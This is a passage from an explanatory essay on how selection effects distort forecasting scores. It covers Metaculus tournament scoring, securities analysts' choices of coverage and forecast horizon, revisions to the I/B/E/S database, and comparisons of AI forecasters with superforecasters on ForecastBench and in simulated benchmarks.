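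The older Relative score removed the gain from copying the median by comparing each person with the median of the other forecasts. In Metaculus' example, a bot that repeats the median gets zero. But most people did worse than the median and had negative scores, which many found demoralizing. Metaculus chose a comparison in which more people could get positive scores, including those who copy the median.

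### Squaring the total in tournaments

The choice of rule matters more in tournaments because they award prize money. Before March 2024, a person's prize was proportional to $e^{\text{score}} \times \text{coverage}$, where the score was the sum of their Relative scores. Someone who copied the crowd exactly scored zero but still earned a share of the prizes, because $e^0 = 1$. With equal coverage, someone who tried to beat the crowd and scored −0.5 would have received 61% as much.

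Under the current rule, Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their Peer scores and gives each a share of the prize pool proportional to the square of that sum. A missed question counts as zero, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally skilled and are the only people in a tournament with positive totals. On 20 questions each would score +30, and on another 20 each would score +5. Ana answers all 40, while Ben answers only the 20 on which he would score +30.

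| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average Peer score on questions answered | +17.5 | +30 |
| Sum of Peer scores | 700 | 600 |
| Prize share if proportional to the sum | 54% | 46% |
| Prize share if proportional to the square | 58% | 42% |

Summing the scores puts Ana first, although averaging them would put Ben first, and squaring the sums widens the gap. If Ben had answered every question, the two would have shared the money equally. Skipping his weaker questions therefore costs him about 8% of the prize pool, compared with 4% without squaring. He should still skip any question on which he expects a negative Peer score.

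Metaculus had other reasons for squaring. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to the sum gave everyone a very small share. The team recalculated the prizes from past tournaments under several formulas. On average, the best forecaster had received 41% of the prize money under the old rule and would have received 21% under squared Peer scores, with 73% going to the top ten. People had entered these tournaments under different incentives, so the figures can't show how forecasters would respond to the new rule.

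The team also considered exponential formulas, but the versions that spread the prizes as it wanted would have penalized latecomers heavily. Someone who joined halfway through would have received only 3% of their potential prize. Under squaring they receive 25%, because half the total becomes a quarter when squared.

The team rejected squared Baseline scores because they would have given the top forecasters too little. The best one would have received an average of 12% of the money. Easy questions were another strong argument for Peer scores. Sylvain imagines adding five questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, on which everyone says 99.9%. Each adds about 100 points to everyone's Baseline total and nothing to anyone's Peer total. If two people had Baseline totals of 1,200 and 600, squaring would split the money 80% to 20%. The five easy questions would raise their totals to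 1,700 and 1,100 and change the split to about 70% to 30%, whereas the split under Peer scores would stay the same.

Squaring creates a small incentive to exaggerate. For someone who is almost sure of a positive total, the expected square equals the square of the expected total plus the variance, so taking risks can increase the expected prize. The effect is small for strong forecasters. If someone expects a total of 600 with a standard deviation of 100, the variance adds less than 3% to the expected square. It matters more for people who expect a total near zero, since they can win money only if they get lucky. Metaculus concedes that these people might win "a tiny bit of money" by making their forecasts more extreme, but considers this an edge case. Sempere and Lawsen had similarly criticized earlier tournaments because paying only the top few places encourages people to distort their forecasts.

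### Weak competition and neglected questions

Like standardized scores, Peer scores can reward people for seeking out weak competition. Suppose 12 people forecast whether a coin will land heads. Eleven say 50%, and one says 0.1%. If it lands heads, each of the eleven gets +56. If it lands tails, each gets −6. Each of the eleven therefore gains 25 points on average for a forecast that required no skill, three times what the forecaster in the earlier table gained by correcting the crowd from 40% to 60%.

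People could also create weak competition with puppet accounts. Metaculus' competition rules, last modified in June 2025, forbid people to enter more than once and disqualify those who do. Bots can't win prizes unless a competition allows them. These rules don't prevent someone from choosing questions that attract other people who forecast recklessly.

Forecasters can gain more safely from neglected questions. In the earlier table, a forecaster got +22 for noticing that a question was settled while the others still said 80%. That forecast made the crowd forecast more current, so the reward served some purpose, but the score measures attention to the news more than judgment. Metaculus admits that people who forget to update may score poorly because they lacked time, and that this makes superior judgment harder to measure. A high Peer average could therefore come from good judgment, frequent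 updating or skill at finding neglected questions.

Sempere and Lawsen point out that comparative scores also discourage people from sharing what they know, because competitors can use the information. Metaculus partly compensates by rewarding comments separately. The Metaculus Cup, a series of tournaments with $5,000 in prizes that Metaculus launched in 2025, sets aside money for the ten best comments, even if their predictions turn out wrong.

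### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The main rules were still in place in August 2026, when Metaculus' help page described Baseline scores, Peer scores and squared tournament totals. Metaculus had also added question weights, which it usually applies when several questions in a tournament are highly correlated. Without them, a forecaster could answer a group of near-identical questions and be rewarded several times for one good guess.

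For tournaments ending after June 1, 2025, Metaculus also raised its minimum prize from $10 to $50 and gave the money that would have gone to smaller prizes to people with higher scores. It did this to reduce administrative costs, but the change also gives forecasters less reason to copy the crowd for a small prize.

The "spot score", a larger change, counts only the forecast standing at one specified time. By default, this is when Metaculus reveals the crowd forecast, so people can't copy it before they are scored. They also gain nothing from returning later to a question that others have neglected. Metaculus had proposed a similar ranking in 2023 to reward judgment without requiring constant updates.

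The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, also scored forecasts at a single moment. Its ranking and $10,000 prize pool depended on the forecasts standing on January 17, and later updates counted only towards the site's general rankings. This is fairer to people who can't follow the news every day, but it gives entrants no reason to keep their contest forecasts current. Metaculus uses time-averaged scores elsewhere because it wants to provide accurate forecasts throughout a question's life.

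## How securities analysts choose what to forecast

Securities analysts also choose what to forecast, but forecasting is their job, and their employers have a stake in what they publish. They tend to follow companies they like and drop those they don't, and most keep their longest-range forecasts private. Their published forecasts are therefore more optimistic than their actual opinions and can also look more accurate.

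### What analysts publish and who keeps the record

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage, which handles investors' trades. According to *Long-Horizon Forecasts* (Balashov and Pisciotta, 2024), these analysts typically cover 10 to 20 companies each. They publish forecasts of the companies' earnings, target prices for the shares, and recommendations to buy, hold or sell. Buy-side analysts do similar work for investment funds, but their employers don't publish research to attract clients.

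An earnings forecast is usually a single number, such as a profit of $2.00 a share, and not a probability, so researchers can't measure its calibration in the sense used so far. They measure the average size of the errors and the forecasts' bias, which is optimistic if the forecasts are too high on average. Much of their data comes from the Institutional Brokers Estimate System (I/B/E/S), a commercial database of analysts' forecasts and recommendations.

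Analysts with more accurate forecasts tend to have better careers. An average of 17% of analysts left the profession each year between 1994 and 2015. Balashov and Pisciotta found that accuracy in the last six months of a company's financial year was the best predictor of an analyst's next career move. Accuracy 12 to 18 months before the year's end was about half as strong a predictor. Buy-side investors also vote for the best analysts in an annual poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, and about 5% of analysts are named "All-Stars" each year.

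### Which companies analysts add and drop

McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied these choices in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, using data from July 1987 to December 1994. Their sample included 523 analysts at 129 brokerages who covered 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). The ratings below come from Sun and Liu (2010), who reused the data in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*.

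| Rating | Strong buy | Buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating of a newly added company | 44% | 25% | 29% | 2% |
| Later rating of a company already covered | 24% | 25% | 41% | 10% |
| Last rating before dropping a company | 23% | 17% | 50% | 11% |
| Rating of a company the analyst went on covering | 31% | 26% | 35% | 8% |

Analysts were nearly twice as likely to give a "strong buy" to a company they had just added as to one they already covered. They rated companies less favorably than usual before dropping them, but seldom told investors to sell. In 40% of cases, the last rating they published before dropping a company was still "buy" or "strong buy".

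The companies' later results suggest that the analysts' opinions were partly right. In the first financial year to end after the rating, median return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' stake) was 14.0% for newly added companies and 12.9% for those already covered. It was lower for dropped companies, and lower still for companies that nobody in the sample covered.

An analyst's decision to add or drop a company also helped predict its later performance, beyond what the rating predicted. Sun and Liu found that newly added companies rated "buy" or "hold" later earned a higher return on equity than others with the same rating. Newly added companies rated "hold" did about as well as existing ones rated "buy". Dropped companies did worse than kept companies with the same rating, except among those rated "strong sell". These are differences between large groups, and they are little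 help in predicting any one company's results. Ratings and decisions to add a company together explained only about 0.3% of the variation in later return on equity.

Published ratings alone therefore give too favorable a picture of what analysts think. From 1995 to 2001, only 4% of recommendations were "underperform" or "sell", according to *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*. Some of this shortage of bad ratings could come from analysts inflating their opinions, but some would exist even if every published rating were sincere.

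### How a cut-off creates an optimistic error

Suppose an analyst privately estimates the earnings of nine companies, each of which will earn $1.00 a share. Three of the estimates are $0.80, three are $1.00 and three are $1.20, so the errors average zero. If the analyst publishes only the estimates of $1.00 or more, and reports them sincerely, the six published forecasts average $1.10, or 10 cents too high. If the cut-off is $1.20 instead, the three published forecasts are each 20 cents too high.

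The error arises because the analyst publishes noisy estimates without adjusting them. An analyst who knew that high estimates tend to be too high would lower them before publishing, and the cut-off would then cause no bias. As with the supermarket forecasts described earlier, choosing well-calibrated forecasts by their size doesn't make them wrong on average.

Dropping companies can create a bias even if the analyst makes the best possible forecast every time. Suppose the analyst forecasts $1.00 a share for ten companies in January, when nobody can tell which five will earn $1.20 and which five will earn $0.80. By summer the analyst can tell, and raises the forecasts for the first five to $1.20 but drops the other five without publishing a revision. If a researcher uses the last forecast for each company, five are right and five are 20 cents too high, so the average error is 10 cents. If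 the researcher leaves out the dropped companies, the average error is zero, but the sample excludes every company that earned less than the January forecast.

Analysts who keep covering a company can also delay reporting bad news. McNichols and O'Brien found a median of 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades. A possible explanation from Stanford Graduate School of Business is that analysts who get early bad news wait to see whether the next news is better.

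Selective reporting seems to have the opposite effect on forecasts for the current quarter. The American Accounting Association describes research by Philip Berger, Charles Ham and Zachary Kaplan, who found that analysts revise these forecasts more often for bad news than for good. The forecasts are too low because analysts tend to leave out good news. Selective reporting can therefore make one part of an analyst's record too optimistic and another too pessimistic.

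### Why most analysts withhold long-range forecasts

Analysts also choose how far ahead to forecast. Balashov and Pisciotta examined about 6.8 million forecasts of US companies' annual earnings from 1994 to 2016. In a typical year, 52% of analysts published at least one forecast two or more years ahead, but only 14% published one three or more years ahead. Almost all analysts have private estimates of distant earnings, because they use them to set target prices and recommendations.

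Long-range forecasts are much less accurate. Balashov and Pisciotta compared forecasts that the same analyst made at different times for the same company and year. Forecasts made at least three years ahead missed by nearly 50 percentage points more than the others, measured as a share of actual earnings. For those made at least two years ahead, the difference was 42 points. For a company that earns $2.00 a share, 50 points is an extra $1.00 of error.

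An analyst who publishes such forecasts can therefore look worse than an equally skilled colleague who withholds them, just as answering hard questions can worsen a forecaster's average Brier score.

Average errors can mislead when analysts forecast at different times. On Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts from professionals and amateurs, sell-side analysts missed by an average of 22 cents a share and buy-side analysts by 15 cents. But the sell-side analysts made their forecasts an average of 254 days before the results, and the buy-side analysts only 37 days before, so these averages can't show which group forecasts better.

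Balashov and Pisciotta argue that some brokerages accept lower accuracy in return for publicity. An early forecast that proves right stands out and can attract clients and trading fees. Publicity matters less to the largest investment banks, which already have many clients and other sources of income. Consistent with this, analysts outside seven leading banks were 11 percentage points more likely to publish a forecast three or more years ahead. The difference was only 5 and 2 points under two other definitions of a leading bank. On Estimize, sell-side forecasts were 26 points more likely than buy-side ones to be made more than a year ahead.

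The employer seems to matter more than the individual. Differences between brokerages explained 67% of the variation in who published these forecasts, and differences between analysts explained 51%. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.)

For analysts outside the seven leading banks, the study also compared careers in the year after they published a forecast three or more years ahead.

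| Outcome in the next year | Difference for analysts who published | Average for all analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the profession | −6.6 points | 17% |
| Moves to a smaller brokerage | −1.1 points | 5% |
| Moves to a larger brokerage | −1.1 points | 5% |
| Becomes an All-Star | +1.2 points | 5% |

Analysts who published long-range forecasts were also less likely to lose their jobs when brokerages merged. Balashov and Pisciotta conclude that these forecasts please an analyst's current employer but make the analyst less attractive to top brokerages, which care more about accuracy. They don't claim to have shown causation, since analysts who publish them may differ in other ways.

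The evidence for greater job security is stronger than the evidence for a career ceiling. In the same analysis, more accurate analysts were slightly less likely to move to a larger brokerage. If those brokerages were rejecting people for inaccurate forecasts, one would expect more accurate analysts to be more likely to move.

The study's evidence that analysts withhold forecasts to protect their reputations is also weak. Balashov and Pisciotta say that All-Stars at the leading banks are particularly unlikely to publish long-range forecasts. Yet their estimates imply that All-Star status raised the chance of publishing by 6.5 percentage points at other brokerages and by 1.8 percentage points at the leading banks. All-Stars at the leading banks were less likely to publish than All-Stars elsewhere, but no less likely than colleagues without All-Star status.

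Analysts may forecast far ahead for reasons unrelated to their employers. *Analysts Cultural Long-Term Orientation and Their Information Production* (2026) found that analysts from cultures that emphasize the long term publish more long-term forecasts.

### When the historical record changed

*Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) showed that past records in the I/B/E/S database of analysts' recommendations had changed, although researchers normally assume that such records stay the same. The study compared seven copies of the database, downloaded between 2000 and 2007, over the period that each pair of successive copies had in common. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed from one copy to the next. The explanations in the table come from Thomson Financial, which ran the database.

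| Change | Number | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation altered | 15,828 | Brokerages changed their rating scales and asked Thomson to restate old ratings |
| Record deleted | 131,413 | Clerks overwrote entries in the table that converts brokerages' wording into a five-point scale |
| Record added | 74,214 | Clerks restored entries that had gone missing |
| Analyst's name removed | 23,838 | Thomson revised its list of which analysts covered which companies |

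A clerical error could erase more than a thousand recommendations. In September 2001, the database lost all 1,716 of one brokerage's "market perform" ratings, which reappeared in November 2002. Thomson also mistakenly included recommendations from eight quantitative research groups and later removed them.

To see how these changes affected research, Ljungqvist and colleagues made a corrected version of the 2007 data that also reversed the restated ratings. In this version, share prices rose an average of 3.02% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 2.30% in the 2004 copy, and fell 4.72% around a downgrade, compared with 3.79%. The errors in the 2004 copy therefore made analysts' recommendations look less informative than they were.

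The errors also made some analysts' skill look more lasting. Ljungqvist and colleagues divided analysts into fifths by how well their upgrades and downgrades had performed over six months, then compared the top and bottom fifths over the next six. The gap was 15.0% larger in the 2001 copy than in the corrected data, 20.5% larger in the 2002 copy and 7.5% larger in the 2004 copy. Analysts with good records still tended to do well afterwards in the corrected data.

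In every copy, recommendations far from the consensus were more likely to have been changed. The affected recommendations were too optimistic in the first three copies and too pessimistic in the next three. Somebody may have been hiding bad calls, but clerical errors could also produce such patterns, because a single mistake removed every "hold" or "sell" from one brokerage. The restated ratings came from brokerages with an interest in their own records, though a brokerage that moves from five grades to three has a legitimate reason to put old and new ratings on the same scale.

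Companies can also influence which earnings forecasts are included in the consensus, which is the average forecast. They benefit from beating it, so they have a reason to want high forecasts left out. Kaplan, Martin and Xie, in *How Optimistic Earnings Forecasts Are Kept in Check*, studied forecasts that I/B/E/S removed from the consensus and found that the removals made it more accurate. They suggest that managers mostly help to identify poor forecasts, because managers deal with I/B/E/S repeatedly and would lose credibility by abusing the process. A more accurate consensus is useful to investors, but with those forecasts removed, it is a poor guide to how accurate analysts were as a group.

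### What motives explain the selection

Most of the likely reasons for choosing favorable companies have little to do with accuracy scores. Analysts who criticize a company may lose access to its managers, who are an important source of information and may hire the brokerage's investment bankers. Good news also brings in more trading fees, since any client might buy a share but only those who own it are likely to sell. Analysts also have limited time, and *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) assumes they prefer to spend it on companies they expect to do well. It uses their coverage to infer those expectations.

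Reputation is another motive, and it comes closer to gaming. McNichols suggests that analysts want to be known for picking winners, and following only promising companies helps them build that reputation. But this would improve their record of picking shares, not necessarily the accuracy of their earnings forecasts.

McNichols and O'Brien found that analysts chose companies based on their prospects. An analyst who wanted the best accuracy score would instead avoid companies whose earnings are hard to predict, whatever their prospects. The two ways of choosing can overlap if struggling companies are also harder to forecast. McNichols and O'Brien also found that forecasts were more accurate for newly added companies, but analysts put more effort into those companies, so the greater accuracy doesn't show that they picked easy ones.

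Analysts sometimes slant what they publish. In *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) compared analysts whose employers had helped a company sell its shares with analysts who had no such connection. The connected analysts gave more favorable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher, possibly because the company will soon report its actual earnings, making an inflated forecast easy to expose.

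Withholding long-range forecasts is the choice that most clearly protects an analyst's accuracy score. But the employer's wishes seem to explain much of this withholding, and an analyst may also decide that a three-year forecast is too uncertain to be worth publishing. The evidence that the record is distorted is much stronger than the evidence that analysts set out to game their accuracy.

### How researchers and ranking firms adjust

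Researchers usually rank analysts only against others who forecast the same company in the same year, a form of the relative scoring that forecasting tournaments use. An analyst who misses a young drug company's earnings by 20% can therefore get a better rank than one who misses a steady electricity company's by 3%, if the 20% error is the smallest of six for the drug company and the 3% error is the largest of six for the electricity company. An analyst's overall score is the average of their ranks across all the companies they cover.

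Forecasts for the same company can still differ in difficulty if analysts make them at different times. Balashov and Pisciotta therefore calculated separate ranks for forecasts made up to 6 months, 6 to 12 months, and 12 to 18 months ahead. They couldn't do the same for forecasts two or three years ahead, because often no other analyst had made such a forecast for the same company.

Separating near-term from long-range forecasts may not make comparisons between analysts completely fair. *Do financial analysts providing long-horizon forecasts accurately forecast near-term earnings?* (2025) found that analysts who issue long-range forecasts are less accurate about near-term earnings, though the difference is smaller for experienced analysts. Long-range work may take time away from near-term forecasts, or less accurate analysts may be more willing to do it.

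Ranks also leave out companies that an analyst has dropped. Researchers can follow these through the companies' published accounts, as McNichols and O'Brien did, but they first need to know when coverage began and ended. *Identification of analyst coverage initiations* counted 28,139 announcements of new coverage between 2003 and 2017. Three common ways of inferring the same events from databases gave totals from 17,229 to 29,391. To avoid mistaking older coverage for new, McNichols and O'Brien counted a company as newly added only if it first appeared more than six months after the analyst did.

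*Institutional Investor* asks investors to vote on analysts, which avoids the problem of averaging errors. Voters can consider whether an analyst covers difficult companies or gives useful early warnings. But Balashov and Pisciotta cite earlier research showing that the votes depend more on an analyst's popularity with clients than on accuracy. The poll therefore replaces the accuracy score instead of correcting it for selection.

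Changes to the historical record can be remedied more simply, by keeping a copy of what analysts said at the time. After Ljungqvist and colleagues reported their findings, Thomson fixed the process that had caused most of the deletions and planned an "as-was" database with the original ratings. But no archive contains forecasts that analysts never published, so researchers can at best set bounds on how much those forecasts would have changed the results.

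## How AI forecasters are compared when they answer different questions

A developer can have an AI system forecast every question on a list, so AI systems skip fewer questions than analysts do. Comparing them with people is still difficult because people have time for only some of the questions, and new systems keep coming out after the old questions have resolved.

### A system that chose when to forecast

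*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes a system that searched for news about a question, had versions of GPT-4 make six forecasts and combined them. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five dates while each question was open. Its average Brier score was 0.179, while the crowds on those platforms scored 0.149.

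The team had used an earlier set of questions to look for conditions under which the system did best compared with the crowd. They then scored the test again, counting only the forecasts that met these conditions.

| Forecasts counted | System | Crowd | Share of forecasts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 51% | 56% |
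| First three dates only | 0.185 | 0.161 | 66% | 100% |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.143 | 84% | 94% |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 22% | 43% |

The system beat the crowd by answering harder questions, which is the opposite of padding a record with easy ones. Its score worsened to 0.240, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%, but the crowd's score worsened more. The first condition removes every question on which the crowd was confident. The system did worse than the crowd on those questions because it rarely gave forecasts near zero. A rough calculation from the table gives scores of about 0.12 for the system and 0.05 for the crowd on the other half of the forecasts.

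This selection was fairer than many because the conditions used only information available before the outcome, and the team chose them using older questions. But when the crowd was uncertain, the system's lead shrank from 0.047 on the older questions to 0.002 on the new test questions, as we would expect if the conditions had looked good partly by luck. The lead under all three conditions was 0.007, which Halawi and colleagues put at just over 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two.

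The system's forecasts seemed to contain information that the crowd's lacked. Averaging the two gave a score of 0.237 under all three conditions, better than either alone. That is a reason to consult the system when the crowd is unsure, but it doesn't mean the system forecasts better than the crowd.

The test set had another selection problem, because it contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this can reveal the answer. For example, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve that early only if the answer is yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions revealed their answers in this way.

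### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. It draws a new set at random every two weeks. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program writes the "dataset questions" from templates, using databases of share prices, armed conflicts and other statistics. The first set had 1,000 questions for AI systems, and people answered 200 of them.

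AI systems had to answer every question, and the benchmark treated a blank as an error. It replaced a missing forecast with 50% on dataset questions and with the crowd's forecast on market questions. Karger and colleagues accepted that the second rule might look too generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage by copying forecasts from the market websites. Under the second rule, a system that forecasts worse than the crowd can improve its score by leaving market questions blank. By August 2026 the rules were stricter, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an online analysis of the benchmark's data and code. Systems had to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark replaced any missing forecast with 50%.

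Filling in blanks doesn't help when two forecasters have answered entirely different sets. ForecastBench therefore also adjusts for difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the adjustment has three steps:

1. Measure each question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.
2. Subtract the difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score and average the results. A negative adjusted score means that the forecaster beat the market.
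3. Convert the adjusted score to an index on which higher is better:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted score} + C}\right),$$

where $C$ is the average difficulty of all the market questions.

Suppose Carla and Dan answer one question each, and these are the only two questions in the pool.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 50% | 10% |
| Forecast | 60% | 20% |
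| Did the event happen? | Yes | No |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Difficulty | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted score | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| Index, with $C$ = 0.13 | 80 | 60 |

Dan has the better Brier score, but the index ranks Carla first because she did better than the market on a hard question, while he did worse than the market on an easy one. Either of them would have scored 64 on the index by copying the market price.

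When questions have no market price, their difficulty has to be estimated from the forecasters' own scores. ForecastBench does this with a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. Like the item response models fitted to the Good Judgment data, this model can link two sets of questions only if some forecasters answered both.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

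### When the adjustment fails

The adjustment is fair if a forecaster's average score difference from the market is the same on hard questions as on easy ones. That condition fails for a forecaster who always says 50%. On questions the market also prices at 50%, the forecaster ties with the market and gets an adjusted score of zero. On questions the market correctly prices at 10%, the forecaster scores 0.25 and the market's expected score is 0.09, so the adjusted score is +0.16. With $C$ at 0.13, the index would be 64 on the first set of questions and 46 on the second, although the forecaster is equally ignorant about both.

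Real forecasters show a milder version of this pattern. Dominus analyzed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and found that when the market's Brier score was 0.1 worse, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 worse. Forecasters also did best relative to the market when its price was close to 50%, as Halawi and colleagues' system had. The adjusted scores differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain prices, twice the margin by which superforecasters had beaten the market.

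The effect on the comparison between people and AI was still small. The difference was 0.013 among the 90 entrants that beat the market or were statistically tied with it. Correcting for the mix of prices in the superforecasters' questions changed their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This correction uses only the market price, so it wouldn't detect an advantage on particular subjects.

### Superforecasters from 2024 and AI systems from 2026

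The adjustment became controversial in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The superforecasters and the AI systems had never answered the same questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one round of forecasts in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. AI systems had answered up to 3,076 market questions from other rounds. The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight, so those 57 questions together count as much as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset questions.

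For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that equally good forecasters would often differ by at least as much. With so few human forecasts, the test could also miss a real difference. The Forecasting Research Institute said that its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

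Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, had already criticized the comparison in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that AI developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions, whereas the superforecasters were new to them in 2024. In July, its *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with few updates, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. It also questioned whether some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require much judgment.

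Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but these are reasonable objections to treating the 2024 forecasts as the best people can do. The adjustment uses the market as its yardstick, which assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate, the adjustment makes the newer AI systems look worse than they are.

The leaderboard changes nightly. The table shows its market-question index in April and on August 10–11, 2026, and the score that submitting the market price from the day forecasts were due would have earned.

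| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best named AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points even though they made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but $C$ rose by 37% as harder questions joined the pool. Carla's index would likewise fall from 80 to 70 if $C$ rose from 0.13 to 0.18 and her adjusted score stayed the same. An index from April therefore can't be compared with one from August.

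The drift doesn't explain why an AI system overtook the superforecasters, because everyone on the leaderboard has the same $C$ on any given day. In April the best AI system was slightly below the market, and in August it was well above. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would give superforecasters and AI systems recent questions in common.

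### How many entrants beat the market price

ForecastBench includes the market price with each market question, so forecasters can do fairly well by copying it. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Human forecasters also saw the prices, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Dominus therefore calculated the score for copying the price given in the prompt, which the essay calls the copier line. That price dates from ten days before the due date, and submitting it unchanged would have earned 70.9 in August 2026. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) scored at or below that line. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

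A stricter test, corrected for the number of comparisons, covered all 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions. It found 442 significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. The test used the adjusted score, which compares forecasters with the more accurate market price from ten days later. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price in the prompt, although Dominus describes them as losing to it. Still, under the benchmark's original rule for blanks, these entrants would have done better by not answering any market questions.

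Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Chance alone could produce about two such results among the 90 entrants whose true lead might be zero. Dominus argues that these two deserve separate treatment because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it was already leading on much of the same data.

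Picking the leader from hundreds of entrants can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues use the example of forecasting 2025 politics before the 2024 US presidential election. A system that assumes one candidate will win, and bases every other forecast on that, has about an even chance of scoring very well. An honest system that allows for both results is less likely to finish first.

Ordinary AI models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and their median index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50% would score 50. Even with the price, these models did slightly worse than they would have by copying it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus, reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds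 of the benchmark and found that superforecasters added far more information.

A forecast close to the market price may have been copied from it or reached independently. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody can tell which of them relied on the price. Paleka and colleagues propose openly giving every system the market price and measuring how much each system improves on it. The adjusted score comes close to doing that.

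### Mixing likely and unlikely events

Subtracting the market's score doesn't give every question the same influence. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who gives these base rates gets an average Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second.

One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but only forecasts the base rate on the events with even odds, for an average score of 0.125. Another forecasts the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, although the first has perfect knowledge of half the subjects. If the market forecasts the base rates, subtracting its score doesn't change the ranking, because a forecaster can still gain at most 0.0475 on average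 on a rare event.

Calibration error can favor a forecaster who states only the base rate over a better-informed one, as in the earlier weather examples. When events are rare, the Brier score favors the better-informed forecaster only slightly. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals who could become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated and has a Brier score only slightly better, at 0.0085.

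### Choosing test cases by their true probability

In a simulated world, researchers can find out how likely an event really was. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (*ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026) paused computer simulations and asked 24 AI models what would happen next. They then replayed each simulation 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city was captured in 300 of the replays, the true probability was 30%. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from the true probability, which removes the luck of a single outcome.

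This also let them choose questions by their true probability. In FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five civilizations compete, they selected 750 questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%. On these questions, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The models' average error was 0.141 and the best model's was 0.103, whereas an even spread gives the constant forecast an error of about 0.07.

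A sensible forecaster can score worse than one who always says 50% if a researcher changes the mix of questions. Suppose 90% of the events matching some description have a true probability of 10%, and the rest have a true probability of 90%. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should say 18%, the average, because that is the best single answer for the events as they naturally occur. That forecast's mean squared difference from the true probabilities is 0.058, compared with 0.16 for always saying 50%. But if the researcher picks equal numbers of both kinds, the error of the 18% forecast rises to 0.262, while the error of the 50% forecast stays at 0.16.

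Selection is only part of the explanation, because the FreeCiv forecasts were weakly correlated with the true probabilities (0.19). The models did much better in a city-building simulation, where 23 of the 24 beat a constant forecast of 50% on questions in the same range. When Lee and colleagues counted all 1,100 yes-or-no questions they had selected from FreeCiv, including rare events, nine models beat the constant forecast.

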